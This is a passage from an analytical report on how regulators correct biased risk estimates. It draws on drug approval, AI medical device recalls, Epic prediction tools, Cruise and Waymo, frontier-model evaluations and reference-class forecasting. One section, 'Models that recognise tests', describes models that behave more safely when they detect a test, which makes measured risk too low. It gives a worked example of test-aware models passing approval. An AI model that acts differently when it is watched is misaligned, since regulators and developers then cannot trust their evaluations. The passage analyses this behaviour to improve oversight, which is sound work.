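The stricter significance level keeps out useless drugs, but it also rejects the effective drug five times out of six. Averaging all the trials keeps out most useless drugs without rejecting the effective one so often, and gives a much better estimate of the benefit. A regulator that sees every trial can still tighten the significance level if it wants fewer false approvals.

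### Harms discovered after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% had had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

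Events were about twice as frequent among drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. A January 2026 study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that entered the market this way from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them (69%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% from Downing and colleagues, because the newer study also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had one of the more serious kinds of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

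A later safety event does not prove that the FDA underestimated the risk. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people. Reviewers could then correctly conclude that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, and that the benefits justify a risk of that size. When the first cases appear among a million users, the label will need a warning even though the reviewers' estimate was right.

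The share of approved drugs that later need a serious new warning doesn't by itself show that reviewers underestimated the risks. If reviewers expected about a third of new drugs to need one within ten years, the results would confirm their judgement, so researchers would have to know what reviewers expected. A new warning may also arise because doctors started giving the drug to patients unlike those in the trials. And a count of new warnings leaves out drugs that proved safer than expected, so it can't show whether the errors average zero.

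Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, and most of the others with safety events stayed on the market with better warnings. The number of safety events is therefore a poor measure of false approvals. Likewise, a regulator that wants to learn from AI incidents should record how many it expected when it approved the system.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The accuracy of approvals also depends on how carefully the regulator checks the evidence. Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies and in return required it to decide most applications by a deadline, at first 12 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority ones.

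Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed this. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the figures. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

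Carpenter then admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed some. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the corrections weakened the result but did not eliminate it.

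Later studies found the same association. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined approvals from 1993 to 2007 and found that the odds of a new boxed warning were about three times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. Downing and colleagues, using a partly different set of drugs, found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved near a deadline. Cohen and colleagues cite two other papers that question how robust the original finding was.

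The association may be due to the difficulty of the applications rather than to haste. Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches, and those drugs may be riskier anyway. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, which fits this explanation.

Cohen and colleagues offer better evidence that haste matters, because they looked at dates that are unrelated to how difficult an application is. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of approvals came in December. Drugs approved in end-of-period rushes later had more reported harms, including deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and they found no sign that companies had timed their applications to benefit from the rush. Reports of harm are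 an imperfect measure because widely used drugs attract more of them, but the American results included a check for how widely each drug was used.

### The cost of caution

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives that faster approval saved, and they note that if regulators are generally too strict, hasty reviews may do more good than harm.

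Delaying an effective drug can kill as many people as approving a dangerous one. If a drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, six extra months of review would lead to about 1,000 deaths, none of which would appear in a database of side effects. Carpenter and colleagues recount that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long the agency took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. Congress imposed the deadlines partly to help patients waiting for treatment.

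Strict standards of evidence can also permanently keep effective treatments from patients. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) examined 23,551 trials and found that results that were not statistically significant often corresponded to important effects. Companies have probably abandoned some effective drugs because a trial was too small or unlucky, though nobody can say how many. A regulator that judged itself only by its safety record would keep getting stricter, because wrongly refusing approval would never count against it.

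### Would the model work for frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI currently lacks much of what makes drug approval possible. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

One requirement is that the product doesn't change after testing. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested, but an AI model can change after approval if someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and either step may make it more dangerous. Regulators would have to decide which changes need a new approval. They would also find it harder to combine evidence across versions, because an incident involving one version may reveal little about another.

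The FDA also approves each drug for particular conditions and doses, and doctors, who can be sued for their mistakes, control most access. A frontier model can write code, give medical advice or help plan a crime, and the company that deploys it may not have built it. The deployer may add its own safeguards or remove existing ones, often without knowing enough about the model to test it properly.

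Drug trials look for harms that doctors already know how to recognise and measure. Liver damage, for example, has standard tests, and reviewers can compare its frequency in thousands of patients. AI regulators face harms that nobody has yet seen and whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Testers tend to try the scenarios they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

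Finally, the FDA can check what companies have done. Trials involve hospitals, doctors and patients, so they are hard to hide. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model privately, and a regulator may never learn of unfavourable results. American officials now test some frontier models themselves, but their tests do not show what the developer's own tests found.

These problems are smaller for narrow systems. For example, software that reads X-rays for collapsed lungs has one defined use and a harm that reviewers can count, and it stays the same unless the developer updates it. The FDA already clears such devices.

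Supporters of approval regulation for frontier AI include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who proposed an FDA-like regime to Congress, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that argued for making models "safe before sale" (Carpenter, 2024, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). One argument for approval is that it helps to create the evidence regulators need. A company that wants to sell its product has to test it as the regulator asks, and will usually test more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. Regulated companies also set up departments to keep records and deal with officials, which makes them easier to oversee.

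The federal drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from the market but gave them no veto over most new drugs. They gained that veto in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement only in 1962. Over the same decades, pharmacology, statistics and trial design improved, partly because of the regulator's demands. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think the obstacles to AI approval may be temporary. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators might detect it, and the cost may limit the industry to a few large companies that are easier to watch. Strict rules also do not always lead countries to compete by weakening their own. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and moved toward it.

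This argument's weakness is that it assumes regulators will have time to learn. Drug regulation improved over most of a century, often after disasters such as the elixir poisonings of 1937. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from, which is a reason to require approval before the tests are mature. But a regulator that did so would have to rely on developers' estimates when those estimates are least reliable.

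## What AI systems already in use show

Regulators have approved more AI medical devices than any other kind of AI system. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 on the FDA's list in September, none of them based on a large language model. In principle, researchers could measure selection bias on this list directly by comparing the error rate each manufacturer reported before clearance with the device's error rate in hospitals.

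The public record lacks performance figures for most AI medical devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's summaries of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 reported a clinical performance study, 218 reported that none had been done, and 180 did not include this information. Only 183 gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients a device correctly clears) were public for only three of those. Researchers have therefore used recalls as a rough sign that a device performed worse than the FDA expected.

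### Recalls and clinical evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, meaning that the manufacturer removed or corrected a product already on sale. The study used the FDA's summaries to sort the devices into those with no clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data, and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients. After adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

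*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines recalls among Windecker and colleagues' 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 7.2% of those whose summaries did not mention one, but only 2.6% of those with a study. Much of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information then had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no real difference. Using their model, they estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

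The two studies agree about the direction of the association but not its size. They are not independent, because both took their devices from the FDA's list in 2024 and so mostly studied the same ones.

Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A manufacturer may recall an AI-equipped scanner because of a part unrelated to the AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, so their estimate is too high if devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study. Ren and colleagues' estimate may be too low, because they adjusted for whether safety databases contained reports of problems with each device. If poor testing leads to problems and problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes some of the effect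 they were trying to measure.

Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Careful companies may run more studies and also build better devices, which would exaggerate the benefit of testing. But the FDA demands more evidence for riskier devices, which would hide some of the benefit. Lee and colleagues recommend prospective testing, but their data give little sign that it works better than testing on existing records. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each after a prospective trial, 1.9 after a test on existing records, and 3.4 without validation.

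Lee and colleagues found that companies with publicly traded shares made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. After adjustment, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for these companies' devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press the companies to launch faster. That would fit the evidence that banks understate risk more when it pays them to, but there are more ordinary explanations. Large listed companies probably sell more machines, and to more hospitals, so more people could discover a fault. Lee and colleagues also counted each affected device separately, so a single fault shared by a product line could add several recalls. Ren and colleagues did not look at ownership.

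Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. They think the FDA's process may be missing early failures. Some of the difference is probably because AI devices are new, since a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by November 2024.

In a third study, *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) trained a classifier on the characteristics of about 1,300 devices, and it distinguished recalled devices from the others almost perfectly. But it may have learned to recognise which file a device came from, which would not help regulators assess a new application. The recall records came from Lee and colleagues, and the data on recalled devices were in a different format from the rest. Grasel and colleagues then used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly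 for the recalled devices.

### What recalls leave out

Recalls are a poor measure of true risk because they depend on people using a device, noticing a fault and reporting it. Grasel and colleagues point out that manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily and that the FDA relies heavily on companies to report problems. If an X-ray system misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist misses it too, there may be no report. A manufacturer that investigates complaints will also have more recalls than a careless one with an equally bad product.

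*From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm. The rate of harm per use or per device is unknown, because nobody knows how many times doctors used the devices without incident. The article also cites a finding that 45% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. When an updated device fails, the version at fault may not be the one the manufacturer tested.

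Even a device that reads scans correctly can harm patients if doctors use it on the wrong people or trust it too much. In Ren and colleagues' study, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of problems with how people used them, more than for any other specific kind of problem. Few studies follow what happens to patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They looked for the trials through the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some.

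None of these studies includes devices that the FDA refused. Without them, and without the manufacturers' original estimates, nobody can tell whether a recall rate of 5% or 6% reflects selection, poor evidence from the whole industry, or the number of faults a sensible reviewer would expect.

### Accuracy at new hospitals

Tests by independent researchers come closer to measuring estimation error. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, also supplies tools that predict which patients are likely to become seriously ill. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 outside studies of these tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Accuracy here is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient who goes on to have the predicted problem than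 to a random patient who doesn't. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0.5 for guessing.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |

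Every outside figure is lower than Epic's, though two are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. These tools did not come from the FDA's list, so the comparison is evidence about developers' estimates in general rather than about the effect of approval.

Some of the gap is due to differences between the patients tested. Three hospitals affiliated with Duke University tested the readmission tool on ordinary inpatients and got 0.72 to 0.76, in line with Epic's own figure. The lowest result, 0.51, was far below that figure and came from an unusual group of 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital.

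The first tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also did worse than advertised on ordinary patients. Its accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.72 at all 11 sites in the review, below the bottom of Epic's range. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons, including that the tool used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the tool may have been credited with detecting what doctors had already noticed.

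Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. They measured accuracies of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version did worse on the same patients at every site, so the original gap came at least partly from a fault that the developer could fix.

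Even so, most of the new tool's alarms were false. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching 60% required an alarm threshold of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another, so a threshold tested at one hospital could miss many more cases at another.

The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care before a blood count was available, because Epic advised against using the tool's scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The exclusion had a reasonable medical basis, as early scores were unstable. But a hospital that read only the headline accuracy would not know how the tool performs on these patients, and the developer had in effect helped decide which patients an outside test included.

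Systems that read scans show a similar pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found that performance fell at new sites in all of them. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, researchers moved a system to a group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity held steady, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without the condition.

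*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) found that systems for detecting bleeding in the brain were 7–8% less sensitive in clinical use than on benchmark data. A drop from 97% to 90% would more than triple the number of missed bleeds. Hospitals still benefited from the systems, as the average time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68. A regulator that refused these systems because of the drop in sensitivity would have prevented that gain.

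Two causes of these drops are easy to confuse. Developers keep the version that scores best on their own data, so some of its score is luck, which disappears on any new set of patients. A new hospital also has different patients, scanners and working habits, which can lower accuracy even if the original estimate was correct. Researchers could separate the two causes by also testing the system on new patients at the original hospital. Suppose the X-ray system with a reported miss rate of 4% misses 4.5% of collapsed lungs among new patients at the hospitals that supplied the test data, and 6% elsewhere. Selection or luck accounts for half a percentage point of the two-point gap, and the change of setting for the other one and a half. A larger test at the original hospitals would correct only the half-point.

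### Driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can change or suspend a driverless car company's permit at any time. It used this power against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, for very different reasons.

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The order states that Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

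The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department also suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The first reason would have applied even if Cruise had shown the whole video. Pulling over after a collision is usually the safe thing to do, so a car that did it would have scored well on a test made up of ordinary collisions. It becomes dangerous in the rare case where someone is under the car. The second reason concerns the evidence regulators use to correct their earlier mistakes. Officials may approve a system on a poor estimate and expect to learn from accidents, but that works only if they hear what happened. The order does not state whether Cruise intended to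 mislead anyone, but the missing footage had the same effect either way.

Waymo's case involves no such accusation, and its overall record is very good. In September 2026 the company reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026.

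This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two analyses counted different kinds of crash, so the difference between 82% and 68% does not show that Waymo exaggerated.

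Yet on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a section of Route 101 closed for construction (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which evidently did not solve the problem. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California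 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo and the DMV can both be right, because a crash rate does not include a hazard that has not yet caused a crash. Suppose a car that drives into a construction zone has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a worker. After ten such incidents, there is a 90% chance that nobody has been hurt, in which case the crash statistics are the same as if the cars had stayed out of the zones. Even if a car did hit a worker, the number of injury crashes would rise only from about 185 to 186, and Waymo could still report an 82% reduction.

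Averaging risk over everyone obscures the risk to workers on closed roads. These workers gain little from Waymo's cars seldom hitting other vehicles in San Francisco. To protect them, a regulator needs a separate estimate for construction zones, which it could get by counting how often the cars enter those zones instead of waiting for injuries.

The ban could be a mistake, because some passengers who can no longer take a driverless car on the freeway will travel with a human driver instead. If Waymo's freeway crash rate is as far below the human rate as its overall rate is, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The strongest reason for the ban is that the cars kept entering construction zones after the company had tried to stop them, so officials had reason to doubt its estimate of how well the next fix would work.

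### Frontier models and weak elicitation

Tests of frontier models mostly measure what a model can do, not how much harm it causes in use. The nearest equivalent to an error in a risk estimate is therefore the difference between the developer's score for a model and the score a better tester gets from it on the same tasks.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several examples. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the examples don't show how good testing is in late 2026, but they do show how much elicitation can matter. In one case, Anthropic tested two of its models on a set of AI research tasks. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same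 model, a difference ten times as large as the 0.03 gain between the two models.

Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which is plausible but not established. Differences in how the two organisations set up the tasks might explain some of the gap.

In another case, researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the model still did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta had therefore badly underestimated the model, but this did not lead to a false approval.

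In the third case, the score depended on how many attempts the model got. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, based on one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. This kind of increase is expected, because a model that succeeds at a task 15% of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 73% of the time.

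Whether a model should be scored on one attempt or several depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who uses a model to look for a software flaw can try all day and keep the one attempt that works, so several attempts give the more realistic estimate. But an attacker trying to break into a well-guarded network may get only one chance before the defenders notice. A developer that always reports single attempts will underestimate the risk in cases where people can keep trying.

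Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked. They are the most extreme errors one critic could find, so their average size doesn't show how far a typical test falls short. To estimate the typical error, researchers would need to choose developers' tests at random and repeat them with more effort.

Developers often do not say what score would worry them, so a higher score would not settle whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI's o3 model matched or outperformed human experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The company concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI did not explain how it drew this conclusion or what result would have changed it. The company might have been right, but without a stated threshold, outsiders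 cannot tell by how much a model passed or whether a better test would have made it fail.

### Models that recognise tests

Besides weak elicitation, a test can underestimate a model's risk because the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. This can happen without anything like a plan, since training uses some artificial exercises and a model may learn to be cautious in situations that resemble them and less cautious elsewhere.

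Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of real cases. It recognises a test with probability *q*, and then behaves safely. The test will measure

measured rate = *p* × (1 − *q*)

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate is a tenth of the real one. As with weak elicitation, repeating the test only makes the wrong answer look more precise, without removing the error.

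Choosing among models by their test results makes this worse. For example, two kinds of model might both do something dangerous in 1% of real cases, but one never recognises tests, while the other recognises 90% of them and behaves safely in those. If a regulator approves any model that gets through 300 test cases without a failure, the first kind will pass 5% of the time and the second 74%. If developers submit equal numbers of both, about 94% of the approved models will be the kind that recognises tests, even though no developer has tried to produce one. The same can happen inside a company that tests many versions of a model and releases the one that behaves best in the tests.

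Comparing an older model with a newer one is harder for the same reason. Suppose the newer model attacks less often in a simulated hacking exercise, but its output also states more often that it is being tested. The newer model may be safer, better at detecting tests, or both, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hacking exercises often involve attacking a target that everyone knows is fake, so a model that treats a scenario as such an exercise may attack when it would otherwise have refused. Testers could check for this by telling the model that the target belongs to a real, unrelated person. If the rate of attacks stays the same, the model is less likely to have attacked only because it treated the scenario as an exercise.

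To check whether a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, a regulator can vary how artificial the test seems while keeping the task the same. If dangerous behaviour becomes more common as the scenario becomes more realistic, the most artificial version led to an underestimate of the risk. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because the model may have recognised every version as a test.

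### Tests that overstate danger

Benchmarks can overstate practical danger even if a model behaves the same way on them as in real use. A typical test question is short and self-contained, while a biological attack takes months of work with materials that may spoil, spill or fail to grow. A model that answers questions about viruses better than an expert may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

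One reader made a version of this argument in reply to Stein-Perlman. The reader wrote that existing tests did not require a long memory or the ability to keep learning during a task, and that this explained much of the gap between a model's scores and its usefulness. On this view, a developer could reasonably require a very high score before treating it as a sign of danger. The argument has weakened since 2025 because models have become better at long tasks.

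An easy test is useful while models fail it. If a model cannot solve a simplified hacking exercise, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, where the software is more complicated and someone is defending it. Anthropic used this reasoning for some of its hacking tests. But once a model passes, the result is weak evidence about whether it could carry out a real attack, and the developer has to rely on harder tests or its own judgement.

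Stein-Perlman reports that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it stopped treating one biology test as able to rule out danger, because the model's score was already too high. For the Claude 4 models, the company said that they were below the test's threshold but did not repeat that the test could no longer rule out danger, which makes the change easy to overlook.

Tests that overstate risk do not cancel out tests that understate it, because approval depends on the result. The system from the threshold model has a true log risk of −3 and should fail a threshold of −4. Suppose that half of all tests understate risk tenfold, the other half overstate it tenfold, and ordinary error still has a standard deviation of 1. The average error in log risk is zero, but the system passes 50% of the tests that understate its risk and only 2.3% of those that overstate it, so about 96% of its approvals come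 from tests that understate the risk. Tests that overstate risk do harm by keeping safe systems off the market.

### How large the bias is for frontier models

Nobody knows how large the selection bias is for frontier models. Developers publish capability scores and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they seldom publish a probability of harm that anyone could later compare with what happened.

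Numerical estimates would not quickly solve the problem for the worst harms. Suppose developers release 20 models and report that each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, when the true figure is one in 100. There is still an 82% chance that no catastrophe will happen that year, in which case the developers' record would look perfect even though they had underestimated the risk a hundredfold.

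Estimates of smaller, more frequent harms would be quicker to check. A developer could predict how often users will get past a model's safeguards, or how often an AI agent will delete files without permission, and then count these events in a random sample of real use. Researchers can also measure the error in capability scores by testing a model after its release and recording how far its best score rises above the one the developer relied on. Neither number would measure the chance of a catastrophe, but if the early estimates were usually too low, a regulator would have good reason to distrust the estimates it cannot check.

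## Correcting estimates with reference classes

A regulator that expects submitted estimates to be too low can decide how far to raise them by checking how wrong similar estimates were in the past. This requires a *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases whose estimates and outcomes are known. British transport planners have corrected cost estimates this way since 2003, and their method, *reference-class forecasting*, is the closest thing regulators have to a tested model.

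### From past overruns to a new budget

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They argued that people who plan a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out, so they underestimate its cost and duration. Reference-class forecasting starts from the similar projects instead. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. It should be large enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
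2. For each project, collect the cost estimated when officials decided to build it and the final cost.
3. Work out how the errors are distributed.
4. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate to match.

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives the current British figures, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. Of 355 rail projects, half cost at most 19% more than estimated, and four-fifths cost at most 60% more. A railway estimated to cost £100 million therefore needs a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance.

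The consultants used statistical tests to decide which projects to group together. They put bridges and tunnels in one class because the two had similar overruns. They recommended a purely British class for road costs, where they had 202 British projects, but an international one for rail, where they had only 18, below their minimum of 20.

A reference class must also contain estimates made at the same stage as the one being corrected. Roads cost 48% more on average than their first outline estimates but only 22% more than their final ones. The official uplift for final road estimates was lower still, at 3%. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is because planners apply the 3% to estimates that already include an allowance for risk. An AI regulator would correct the same error twice if it learned a correction from developers'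 raw test results and applied it to estimates that already contained a safety margin.

### Whether it reduced overruns

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the main study of the British record. Before the government made the method compulsory for large projects, a Treasury review of 50 large public projects found an average cost overrun of 38%. Park examined 39 large transport projects approved after the change and completed before 2019, and found an average overrun of 5%.

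This shows that budgets became more realistic, but not that projects became cheaper or better managed. Park measured overruns against budgets that included the added contingency. If planners had added 31% to every budget and built as before, the average overrun would also have fallen from 38% to about 5%. The comparison is also rough, because the 38% figure comes from a different study that was not limited to transport.

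Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had simulated each project's own risks instead of using a reference class. The American budgets were supposed to be sufficient for 70% of projects but were sufficient for only 53%. The British budgets were supposed to be sufficient for half and were sufficient for 62%. With 39 British projects, a result at least that good would occur by luck about one time in ten, but luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as the American one.

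Individual British estimates remained poor, with final costs ranging from 58% below budget to 176% above it. An uplift can correct the average error for a class of projects, but it can't identify which projects will go wrong.

Other evidence is mostly favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles, many of which found that the method produced more accurate estimates than conventional methods. One exception was a study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank. Reference-class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some worth building, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better.

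Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against deliberate underestimation. Flyvbjerg, who introduced it to transport planning, thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of the errors. Kahneman told Park that it should also work against deception, provided an independent agency does the checking, because past outcomes replace the promoter's judgement. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, but promoters can offset a correction they know about. For example, if a regulator multiplies every reported risk by eight, a dishonest developer can divide its estimate by eight before submitting it.

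### Shrinkage

The threshold model shows what the correction should be when the errors are honest. True log risks have mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and test errors have standard deviation *s*. With normal distributions, the best prediction of the true log risk is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the true values and the estimates, divided by the variance of the estimates. The errors are independent of the true values, so the covariance is t² and the variance is t² + s². An average estimate needs no correction, so the line passes through *m*:

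corrected log risk = m + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (estimate − m)

This is the general formula for *shrinkage*, which moves noisier estimates further toward the average of their reference class. With *m* = −3 and *t* = *s* = 1, a submitted estimate of −4, or one in ten thousand, becomes −3.5, or about one in three thousand. A developer must submit an estimate of −5 for the regulator to judge the system at −4.

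The table shows how the required estimate depends on the test error when the limit is −4. It also gives the chance of approval for a safe system (true log risk of −5) and a dangerous one (true log risk of −3).

| Test error *s* | Estimate needed | Safe system approved | Dangerous system approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.25 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 1 | −5 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | −6.25 | 20% | 1.5% |

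A noisy test helps a dangerous system to pass if the regulator does not apply shrinkage. Shrinkage removes almost all of this advantage and gives a developer with a safe system a strong reason to pay for an accurate test. It has these effects only if the regulator knows how noisy each test is.

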